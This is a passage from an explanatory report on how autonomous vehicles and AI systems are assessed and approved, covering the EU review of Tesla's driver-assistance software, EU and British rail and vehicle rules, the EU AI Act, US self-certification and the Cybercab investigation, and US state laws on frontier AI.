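The committee discussed the system in May but didn't vote. According to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026), national authorities were expected to study RDW's information first. Some states accepted the Dutch approval without waiting for the committee. Lithuania was the first, followed by Estonia, and Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June.

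Regulators can share a concern about speeding and still decide differently. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official was worried about speeding, but that Estonia accepted the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority also said that drivers bear full responsibility for keeping to the limit. Making the driver responsible determines whom the police can fine, but it doesn't reduce how often the car speeds. Sweden, however, indicated that it might oppose EU-wide approval over speeding.

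Tesla eventually changed the system. Drivers could previously set a speed up to 50% above the limit, but in November RDW approved a reduction to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). This lowers the highest setting in a 50 km/h zone from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Jakobi adds that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers get warnings earlier. The new name directly addresses one of the Nordic complaints.

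Political support grew too. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that the German transport minister wanted fast EU-wide approval. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so its vote matters a great deal for the 65% requirement. By early December, though, it hadn't accepted the Dutch approval itself. Italy accepted it in November and became the most populous country to begin a rollout.

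The twelve states that authorised the system won't necessarily all vote for it. Estonia, for example, accepted it at home but left its committee vote undecided. A state may be willing to try the system on its own roads, where it can watch the results, without wanting to impose it on a neighbour whose roads are much icier.

Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the December meeting moved from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th. The meeting's draft agenda is the first to list a possible vote. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but on 2 December Jakobi reported that a Commission letter showed everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to address safety concerns. Two days later, Matta reported in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission was still asking for changes and that Tesla's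 chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped for approval before the end of the month.

### Tesla's evidence and its critics

Tesla argues that delaying approval leads to deaths because its system prevents crashes. GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reports Tesla data in which collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system on than with manual driving alone. If that comparison were fair, refusing approval would be a serious mistake. But RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so crash figures from American roads would be weak evidence about the European system.

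Tesla also produced a study about Europe and sent its research to regulators there. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the company's methods. It published their criticisms in October in *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), an investigation carried by Claims Journal. All seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

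One problem with the study was that it compared Tesla's professional engineering drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners across Europe driving any Tesla. Suppose professionals brake hard 4 times per 1,000 km and ordinary owners 10 times, whether or not the system is on. The comparison would show a 60% reduction in hard braking even though the system had no effect. A fairer study would compare the same drivers on similar roads with the system on and off.

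The cars using the system had also covered too few miles for the study to compare crash rates. They had driven tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, against hundreds of millions for Teslas under manual control. Tesla used substitute measures: honking, infrequent use of indicators, rapid acceleration or deceleration, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering.

When crashes are rare, it is reasonable to count more frequent events such as hard braking instead, provided they predict crashes. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. They thought hard braking was better, but said that its relationship to crash rates isn't well established either. A cautious system might brake hard less often and still fail to detect a cyclist once in a million kilometres.

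The researchers were criticising the studies Tesla had distributed, not RDW's confidential assessment. RDW's data covered 1.8 million km (about 1.1 million miles), more than Tesla's European study, and RDW used recent models for comparison instead of all Teslas. The criticism therefore seriously weakens Tesla's claim to save lives but doesn't show that RDW was wrong to find equivalent safety. Still, RDW's data came from test vehicles, and if trained drivers drove them, its comparison could have the same flaw.

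Claims Journal also reported in September that a Belgian safety group had found that the system often misreads speed limits. The system works out the limit from cameras and map data. If it mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h one, a driver using the full 10% margin could still travel at 55 km/h, nearly twice the real limit. The November change reduces deliberate speeding but doesn't correct misread signs, so safety still depends heavily on drivers staying attentive enough to catch these errors.

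ETSC doubts that drivers will keep paying attention, arguing that more capable assistance makes this harder. RDW answers that the system monitors drivers' eyes, checks that their hands are available, and locks out those who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Both could be right, since monitoring can detect a driver looking away more easily than one who is watching the road but thinking about something else.

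### RDW's independence

Reuters also obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. The emails show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. RDW staff often replied in a conciliatory tone and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on regulating autonomous vehicles who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality.

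RDW replied that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently", and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence or thoroughness. It didn't comment on the emails themselves.

Regulators have to talk to manufacturers, especially about technology that has no settled test. A friendly email is weak evidence of bias, and agreeing on a test method can be sensible. Tesla's influence over the methods is more worrying, because a company that helps choose the tests may steer them away from its system's weaknesses. The published accounts don't show which tests RDW dropped or changed, or whether a stricter examination would have changed the decision.

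This concern matters more because the procedure lets a manufacturer choose which member state's authority to apply to, and the other states then rely heavily on that authority's research. Those states can correct a lenient first assessment only if they examine the evidence closely themselves.

### Why the regulators disagree

The clearest cause in the public record is that RDW and ETSC differ over what the system must achieve, so a system could meet RDW's standard without meeting ETSC's. RDW had to decide whether it was at least as safe as the existing rules require. ETSC wants evidence that it provides a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires in cars, and that it creates no new risks. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* says that no public evidence supports either claim.

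Estonia and Sweden disagree more about responsibility than about facts. Both were concerned about the car speeding, but Estonia was satisfied that the driver would be legally responsible for it. More test data could show how often the car speeds, but not whether it is acceptable to rely on the driver to prevent it.

Differences in operating conditions probably contribute to the disagreement too. Finnish and Swedish officials have good reason to care more about ice than Dutch officials do, much as the shuttle's assessor cared about wet nights. RDW says it tested in extreme weather, but it hasn't published how much of that testing was on ice. If little of it was, tests in Finland or Sweden could resolve this part of the dispute.

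Political or commercial pressure is a less well supported explanation for the disagreement. Tesla applied pressure, and ministers have taken sides. But some authorities both praised the system's driving and objected to its name or speed settings, which suggests that they were judging its features separately.

### What the sealed file leaves unknown

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. RDW says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information and that the law limits what it can release. Other national authorities should know more than the public, because Article 39 entitles them to a file with test descriptions and results. It isn't clear how detailed that file was, or whether it included the raw data.

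Outsiders therefore can't check several things that would help explain the disagreement: who drove the 1.8 million km, how often those drivers had to intervene, how often the car misread a speed limit, and whether Tesla changed the software during the tests.

The same difficulty arises after crashes. Popa describes two American drivers who died in October 2025 when their Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla removed the software version and the description of the crash from both public reports. The European software is different, so these crashes can't simply be counted against it, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether the same fault could occur in Europe.

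Some of this secrecy may be justified, since test records can reveal how a competitor's product works. But publishing how many kilometres were driven on ice, or how many times a driver had to take over, seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

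## Whose judgement prevails where a regulator must approve the system?

RDW itself examined Tesla's system instead of relying on a separately appointed assessor. Where the law gives an assessor a formal role, the assessor's power varies widely. On EU railways, the assessor advises the company, which may disagree. Under parts of the EU's AI Act, the developer can't lawfully sell the system without the assessor's certificate. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the regulator itself assesses the vehicle, and its opinion is decisive.

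### The assessor advises: EU railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how companies should assess the risks of a significant change to the railway, such as new signalling. The company proposing the change assesses the risks. Under Article 6, an assessment body then examines both how the company did the work and whether the results are suitable. The company normally appoints that body itself.

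The company also decides whether a change is significant enough to need an assessor. It has to consider how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether anyone could monitor or reverse it, and how it adds to other recent changes. The assessment body doesn't review this decision, according to Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, guidance from the EU Agency for Railways. A company could therefore avoid an assessment by wrongly classifying a change as insignificant, though that classification would be hard to defend for an autonomous system, which is likely to be novel and complex.

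Under Article 15(1), the company determines "if and how" to take the assessor's conclusions into account, and it must justify and document any part it disagrees with. Jovicic gives the example of a company that decides, against the assessor's opinion, that its safety measures will keep the risk acceptable, and then monitors in service whether they do. If these rules governed the shuttle, its developer could reject the finding about wet nights, document its reasons, and monitor the collision record. Pedestrians would bear the risk until monitoring eventually showed who was right.

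Article 16 then requires the company, even if it has overruled the assessor, to sign a written declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. The declaration must draw on the assessor's report, but the article does not require the report to be favourable.

The assessor has a little more power over the method a company uses to show that a risk is acceptable. The company can follow a code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimate the risk directly. The assessor may not impose any of these methods, but if the company relies on a code that the rail industry doesn't widely recognise, the code must be acceptable to the assessor. Autonomous systems have few established codes, so a similar rule would give their assessors much more influence than it gives rail assessors.

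### When can the rail regulator ask for more?

If a change needs no authorisation, the company's decision is final unless the regulator intervenes later. If a new vehicle or another major part of the railway needs authorisation, Article 15(2) requires the regulator to accept the company's declaration in making its decision. Under Article 15(3), the regulator may request additional checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate "a substantial safety risk".

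This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which can't just point out that there is too little evidence from the shuttle on wet nights. It could argue that the upper limit of 333 injury collisions per million km is a substantial risk, but the regulation doesn't define "substantial risk", and the limit only shows that the evidence hasn't ruled out a rate that high. The regulator would have a stronger case if it also had a physical reason for concern, such as test images in which heavy rain hides pedestrians from the cameras.

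Jovicic describes the duty more softly, writing that the regulator must take the declaration "into account". The difference could matter because a regulator that takes a declaration into account can weigh it against the assessor's objections, while one that must accept it needs a strong reason not to. Jovicic's note is guidance, but the regulation is law, and it uses the word "accepted".

The rule had a practical purpose, although it looks lenient. Jovicic recalls that European countries developed their own railway safety rules until the early 2000s, and that international services often faced unnecessary extra checks. Requiring regulators to justify further demands makes it harder for them to repeat another country's work or protect a local manufacturer.

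It also suits an industry with settled ways of showing that a system is safe. In 2015, the Commission added numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs no more than once in 10 million operating hours. For accidents that typically affect many people and cause several deaths, the limit is once in a billion hours. The company must also control design faults through suitable quality processes.

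Road testing could hardly show that the shuttle meets such a target. At an average of 20 km/h, its 1.2 million test kilometres took 60,000 hours. If no potentially fatal failure occurred, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/60,000, or one failure per 20,000 hours, which is 500 times the rate allowed by the less demanding target. Railway engineers can combine testing with analysis of well-understood components, but such analysis is much harder for software that has learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. A presumption in the company's favour is therefore riskier for the shuttle than for conventional signalling.

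### Notified bodies and second assessors

A notified body has more freedom to depart from the risk assessment than the regulator does. Where a technical specification requires one, the notified body must accept the company's declaration under Article 15(4) unless it justifies and documents its doubts about the assumptions or the appropriateness of the results. It doesn't have to demonstrate a substantial safety risk. If the shuttle's developer had assumed that pedestrians behave the same way in heavy rain as in sunshine, a notified body could reasonably refuse to rely on that assumption without proving that anyone was in danger.

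A notified body, a private certifier chosen by the company, can object more easily than a public authority, partly because it is responsible for its certificate. Jovicic explains that it remains fully responsible even if it subcontracts the risk review to an assessment body. It would be unfair to hold the notified body responsible for a conclusion that it had good reason to doubt but no power to question.

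Under Article 15(5), once a company has accepted a system through the required process, another assessment body examining the same system may not call the earlier report into question. This applies only if the company will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and has applied equivalent risk acceptance criteria. If an assessor in a dry city had accepted the shuttle, that decision would not bind an assessor in a city with frequent storms. According to Jovicic, the new assessment should concentrate on the differences, so the second assessor would examine the effects of rain but would not reassess the brakes.

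The rule protects the earlier report, including any objections in it. A developer that put the shuttle into service despite a critical report couldn't easily hire a second assessor to contradict that report for the same service. But Article 15 doesn't expressly stop the company from looking for a more agreeable assessor before it accepts the system. Accreditation provides some protection, because regulators and notified bodies can complain about an assessor's poor work to the body that accredited the assessor, which can restrict or withdraw the accreditation.

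Companies can sometimes avoid two separate judgements by choosing the regulator as their assessor. The regulation allows this for certain changes that need authorisation, if the regulator offers the service and keeps its assessment work demonstrably independent of its other functions. This prevents duplicated work but removes one of the two chances to notice a mistake.

### What changed in Britain

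The 2015 amendment did not change Articles 6, 15 or 16. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and it became part of domestic law on 1 January 2021, as the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, explains in *European railway safety legislation*.

The UK government's *Rail Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* made the British changes. They kept the substantial-risk test in Article 15(3), removing only its reference to an EU directive. They also deleted Article 12, which let companies use assessors who met fewer of the formal requirements when no other country had to recognise the result.

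The change to notified bodies' powers is less clear. Article 15(4) applies to the risk assessments described in Article 2(3)(a), but the British regulations, as originally made, deleted Article 2(3)(a) and kept the reference to it in Article 15(4). This was probably an oversight. In its guidance, ORR still tells approved bodies, which do the notified bodies' job in Britain, to accept the company's declaration unless they justify and document their doubts.

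ORR's guidance also makes the company responsible for deciding whether to implement the change, whatever the assessor's role. If the change needs authorisation, ORR receives the assessor's report and the company must record any disagreement in the technical file, so ORR learns about the dispute before it decides whether to authorise the change. ORR doesn't intend to act as an assessor itself. British assessors must recognise each other's reports under the same conditions as before, but the EU no longer accepts British reports.

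### The assessor certifies: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some assessors the power to stop a product from reaching the market. For example, EU medical device law requires an assessor called a notified body to certify a hospital ventilator whose AI adjusts a patient's breathing without a nurse directing each change. The AI Act adds its own requirements to the same assessment, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If the notified body chosen by the manufacturer refuses a certificate, the manufacturer can't write down why it disagrees and start selling anyway, as a railway company could with its assessor's report.

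The manufacturer can try to satisfy the objection, challenge the refusal or apply to another notified body. Under medical device law, it may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. Regulators can allow an uncertified device only in narrow circumstances, such as a public health need.

A certificate records the notified body's finding that the system met the legal requirements at the time. With it, the manufacturer can sign its declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and sell throughout the EU, and no member state may demand a second certificate for the same requirements. The certificate does not prove that the ventilator is safe for every patient in every ward, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the product. Certificates for AI in regulated products last at most five years, and a substantial modification to the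 system requires a new assessment.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can still order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system if they find that it breaks the rules. Article 82 also lets them demand action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so a valid certificate does not stop a regulator with evidence of danger from acting. The regulator must give reasons, and the Commission can review whether the measure was justified. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw its own certificate.

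This arrangement covers fewer autonomous systems than one might expect. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that screens job applicants, the developer assesses its own system, so no outside certifier is involved who could disagree. The Act also leaves road vehicles and trains mainly to their own sectors' laws. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules, but the shuttle would not need an AI Act certificate.

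The Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to products such as the ventilator. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The negotiators also agreed to postpone the date for the separately listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The ventilator's manufacturer already needs a certificate under medical device law.

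### The regulator assesses for itself: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the transport secretary's opinion decisive. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle if they consider that it satisfies the self-driving test and meets any other initial requirements. The test requires a vehicle to have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and to be capable of doing so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

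The Act's provisions on authorisation give no role to an independent assessor. A developer could still commission one and submit the report as evidence, but the minister wouldn't have to follow it or, under those provisions, explain why not. A developer that hid an unfavourable report would risk prosecution, because the Act creates offences for withholding information relevant to vehicle safety or giving false information about it.

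The minister can also agree with part of an objection. Whether a vehicle satisfies the test depends on where and in what circumstances it will drive, and the authorisation must specify both. The shuttle could therefore get permission to drive on dry days but not on wet nights. That limit would work only if the shuttle could tell when the rain had become too heavy. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, includes this ability among the requirements the government might impose.

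On the railways, the company chooses how to show that a risk is acceptable. Under the Act, by contrast, the minister writes a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. The minister can therefore settle in general terms how safe is safe enough before judging any particular vehicle.

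In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, the UK government proposes to require only that automated vehicles match careful and competent drivers. It argues that a stricter standard would be hard to define and would delay the safety benefits. An assessor who found the proposed standard too low would be objecting to government policy, not to the developer's evidence.

After authorisation, the minister can still change, suspend or withdraw it without the company's agreement if satisfied that the vehicle has broken a requirement, committed a traffic infraction or stopped meeting the self-driving test. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion alone while investigating. That threshold is much lower than the one for a rail regulator, which must demonstrate substantial risk before it can ask for more analysis. A late warning from the shuttle's assessor could justify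 suspending wet-night service while someone collected better data.

### How much of the British system exists?

No vehicle can receive this authorisation yet, because the Act forbids it until the safety principles take effect. The consultation on those principles closed only on 9 September 2026. According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The government still has to consult on the details of the authorisation process. In an earlier call for evidence, it asked what evidence applicants should supply and when a software update should require a new authorisation, so it could yet decide to require an independent assessment.

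Driverless pilots can start sooner under other powers. A vehicle special order exempts a vehicle from specified rules on construction and use, and the government separately decides whether to list it as self-driving. Applicants must provide evidence about the vehicle, its safety case, their safety management and the operator, according to the UK government's *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* adds that the special order assessment covers driving capability, cyber security, software updates and operational management.

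The VCA, a government agency, will carry out both type approval and the separate authorisation under the full system. The Department for Transport describes supervision in service as the job of an "in-use regulator". Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose four-year review led to the Act, debated whether Britain needed one safety body or two. A single body could use what it learned during authorisation to recognise problems on the road, and companies would deal with only one regulator. But it might be slow to admit that it should never have authorised a vehicle. A separate in-use regulator would have less reason to defend the original decision, although it would need access to the authorisation file and enough engineers to understand it. The case for two bodies is stronger when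 the law doesn't require an outside assessor, because with a single body, nobody independent may check the original decision.

For passenger services, another public body also has a say. The Act's rules on permits for these services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government grants the permits, but for a service in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, as the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains. The authority may consider local transport policy as well as safety, so it could block a service whose vehicles the minister considers safe. The committee wants Transport for London to grant the permits itself. It is also unconvinced that safety results from American cities will hold on London's complex roads.

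The table compares the arrangements, leaving out appeals and emergency exemptions.

| Regime | Who appoints the assessor? | Does the finding bind? | Who can override it? | What reasons must they give? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU railways, changes needing authorisation | Usually the company | No | The company can reject it; the regulator can ask for more checks | The company must justify and document its disagreement; the regulator must demonstrate a substantial safety risk |
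| EU railways, where a technical specification requires a risk assessment | The company, or a notified body that subcontracts the work | No | The company, and the notified body when it certifies | The company must justify its disagreement; the notified body must justify and document its doubts |
| British railways, changes needing authorisation | The company; ORR doesn't offer to act | No | The company can reject it; ORR can ask for more checks | As in the EU, with the company's disagreement in the technical file |
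| EU AI Act, where a notified body must certify | The developer chooses the notified body | Yes, a refusal keeps the system off the market | Market surveillance authorities can act against a certified system | The authority must explain the breach or the risk it has found |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, once in operation | The Act requires no outside assessor; the VCA will assess | No, the minister's opinion decides | The minister | For a forced change or withdrawal, a ground listed in the Act; for a temporary suspension, a suspicion that one exists |

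## What happens where no regulator approves the system in advance?

European and British regulators decide whether to approve a new vehicle before the public may use it. In the United States, a car manufacturer declares that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can then put it on the road. An assessor's objection has no formal effect in this system, and the regulator might not form an opinion until the vehicle is carrying passengers. Similarly, the state laws that cover developers of general-purpose AI require documents and, in Illinois, audits, but not approval.

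### Self-certification in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to. Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that the law forbids anyone from issuing a certificate if, with reasonable care, they would have reason to know that it is false or misleading in an important respect. A manufacturer therefore needs a reasonable basis for its certificate, but not anyone else's agreement.

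If NHTSA finds that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect, it can order a recall, though manufacturers usually start one themselves. Waymo recently recalled thousands of robotaxis and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A recall can correct a fault across a whole fleet, but only after vehicles with that fault have driven on public roads.

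A manufacturer that can't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. For commercial service, the agency generally must find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies, according to the law firm Covington (2026). This comes close to approval in advance, but it covers only the equipment that needs the exemption. Some states also require their own permits, as California does for driverless cars.

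The federal standards barely cover how well a machine drives. The brake standard, for example, sets stopping distances but doesn't cover whether the brakes come on when they should, which NHTSA calls "an independent question". If the shuttle had conventional controls and good brakes, its developer could certify it under federal law and run it on wet nights despite the assessor's objection. The developer wouldn't have to send NHTSA the assessor's report first, so the agency might only learn of the problem from a crash report.

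### The Cybercab investigation

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency will examine how far Tesla's certificate depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

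A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully. One request concerns the brake standard, which requires a foot control for the main brakes. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself.

This argument has some force for mirrors, which would help nobody in a car without a driver. It is weaker for the brakes, because the standard specifically mentions a foot control. In June, NHTSA proposed removing that requirement for vehicles that humans will never drive. This suggests that the agency thinks the requirement currently applies to them, although agencies also amend rules simply to make them clearer.

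Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tried the same approach in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and the standoff lasted about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox applied in September 2025 for relief from parts of eight standards and received approval in July 2026, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026). The law limits Zoox to 2,500 of these vehicles a year. Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs, so it has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption.

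Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's order and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that Tesla had responded, but that its public response was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Rivers reported no decision from NHTSA.

The comparison with the shuttle is limited because no independent assessor is publicly involved and the dispute is mostly about what the standards require. NHTSA could find that the Cybercab breaks the brake standard, or accept the certificate, regardless of how well the vehicle drives. If the agency finishes rewriting its standards, the disagreement could disappear for future vehicles even if no one has determined how safely the Cybercab drives.

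A separate complaint is more like the assessor's concern about wet nights, because it is about how the vehicles drive. In October, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency's opening document, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes, and the petitioner supported the allegation with three links to video footage, which is thin evidence of a widespread fault.

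The Dutch regulator examined Tesla's driver assistance before Dutch drivers could use it. The Cybercab was already in service when its examination began, so passengers and other road users bear any risk while Tesla and NHTSA argue. Those people also benefit sooner if the Cybercab is safer than the cars it replaces.

### What does a UL 4600 assessor check?

An American developer can still choose to have its safety case assessed. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is credible. Its publisher, the non-profit ULSE, reports that the driverless truck company Gatik bases its safety case on the standard.

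UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor need not come from outside the company. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by one of the standard's principal contributors, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case covers everything it needs to and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts on the development team do the deeper technical assessment.

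An assessor with this narrower job could have passed the shuttle. The file might be complete, with a claim about wet nights, a link to the 9,000 km of test records and a technical review by the developer's engineers. A good auditor would probably ask why 9,000 km was enough, but the development team would be mainly responsible for answering.

Allowing an employee to do the audit has practical advantages. Employees already know the product and can read confidential design files, and the developer doesn't have to show technical information to a third party. The danger is that the assessor's manager wants the product to launch, so the protection from pressure that Froome recommends matters even more here.

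UL 4600 also sets no limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum rate of injury collisions. The developer has to choose an acceptance criterion and justify it. A single limit would hardly suit a slow delivery robot, a city shuttle and a motorway truck. It would also be odd for a standards committee to decide how much danger the public should accept, even if the committee includes consumer groups and government agencies alongside carmakers and insurers.

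Two companies could both conform to UL 4600 while aiming for very different levels of safety. An assessment report describes how far a company met the standard's requirements, but not what is in the safety case. A regulator or passenger who sees only the report can't tell which company set the stricter target.

### Federal proposals for safety cases

In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national programme for overseeing automated vehicles. Applicants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management, so NHTSA would have learned of an assessor's objections much earlier.

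NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington reports that industry commenters had suggested few companies would take part, while safety advocates had objected that a voluntary programme wouldn't be comprehensive enough. Both criticisms seem fair, because a company that can already certify its own vehicle has little reason to invite more scrutiny, especially if its evidence is weak.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would require safety cases for autonomous trucks and some other commercial vehicles. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Manufacturers would then have to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The rules would not cover most robotaxis, but could cover a shuttle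 that carried enough passengers.

Even then, the manufacturer would certify its own vehicle. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that this may raise questions about how regulators will judge whether a safety case is adequate. A regulator can measure a truck's stopping distance, but proving that an argument about rare events is too weak would be harder. An independent assessor's report could help, but the summaries by Sidley and by Peters and colleagues don't mention a requirement for one.

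The bill wouldn't protect manufacturers from lawsuits in return for a safety case. For trucks that drive themselves without a human ready to take over, the manufacturer would normally assume a human driver's duties while the truck is driving. Sidley takes this to mean the manufacturer would count as the driver for liability purposes. The bill also leaves in place existing rules on strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

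The bill is very unlikely to become law this year. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, but the full House had never debated or voted on it as of 6 November, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Davis, who writes for an advocacy group that opposes the bill, counted fewer than 20 working days before the new Congress. Unfinished bills lapse then, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat who expects to lead the committee next year, wants to use this one as a starting point.

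NHTSA is working on a different approach for automated vehicles, based on tests of driving skills. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. In mid-2026, Sidley reported that the agency had no proposed rule pending or imminent.

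Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the libertarian think tank the Reason Foundation, told its magazine Reason (2026) that performance standards are a poor fit for driverless technology because there is no agreement yet on a suitable standard or how to test it. But a safety case doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether its evidence is good enough. Tests would leave less room for disagreement about the situations they cover. A regulator could, for instance, require the shuttle to stop for pedestrians on a dark, wet track, but the assessor could still ask about a flooded road that wasn't part of the test.

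### State laws on general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models can write software, answer questions and control other programs, so listing everything a test should cover is even harder. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers of advanced models, but none requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so the law has no rule about what follows an adverse audit.

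Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A developer could release a model despite an outside evaluator's objection, but it would take a legal risk by telling the public that the evaluator was satisfied.

Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence. SB 53 doesn't give developers immunity from such claims, even if they fully followed their published frameworks.

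New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like SB 53, the Act does not require an independent audit, so it sets no consequences for an adverse one. The state enforces the Act, which gives injured people no new right to sue.

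Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits aren't licences, so a critical auditor can't keep a model off the market the way a notified body can under parts of the EU's AI Act.

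An adverse audit could still have serious consequences. It could give state officials a reason to investigate, and lawyers for anyone later harmed would want to know what the auditor had warned about. The audit requirement doesn't by itself settle who pays for harm. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet how frank the auditors will be.

### Should a private verifier's approval protect the developer?

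Some proposals would give a private assessment much more legal weight. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate as an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats the claim if the developer proves it. The bill didn't pass that year. Later proposals keep the idea of licensed private verifiers, often called "independent verification organisations".

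A weaker form of protection is a rebuttable presumption. The court starts by assuming that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can present evidence that it didn't.

If a similar law covered the shuttle, the developer might find a second verifier to certify it after the first assessor objected. An affirmative defence would then defeat the pedestrian's claim, however good the first assessor's reasons were. If the law created only a rebuttable presumption, the pedestrian could show the court the first assessor's report and might still win.

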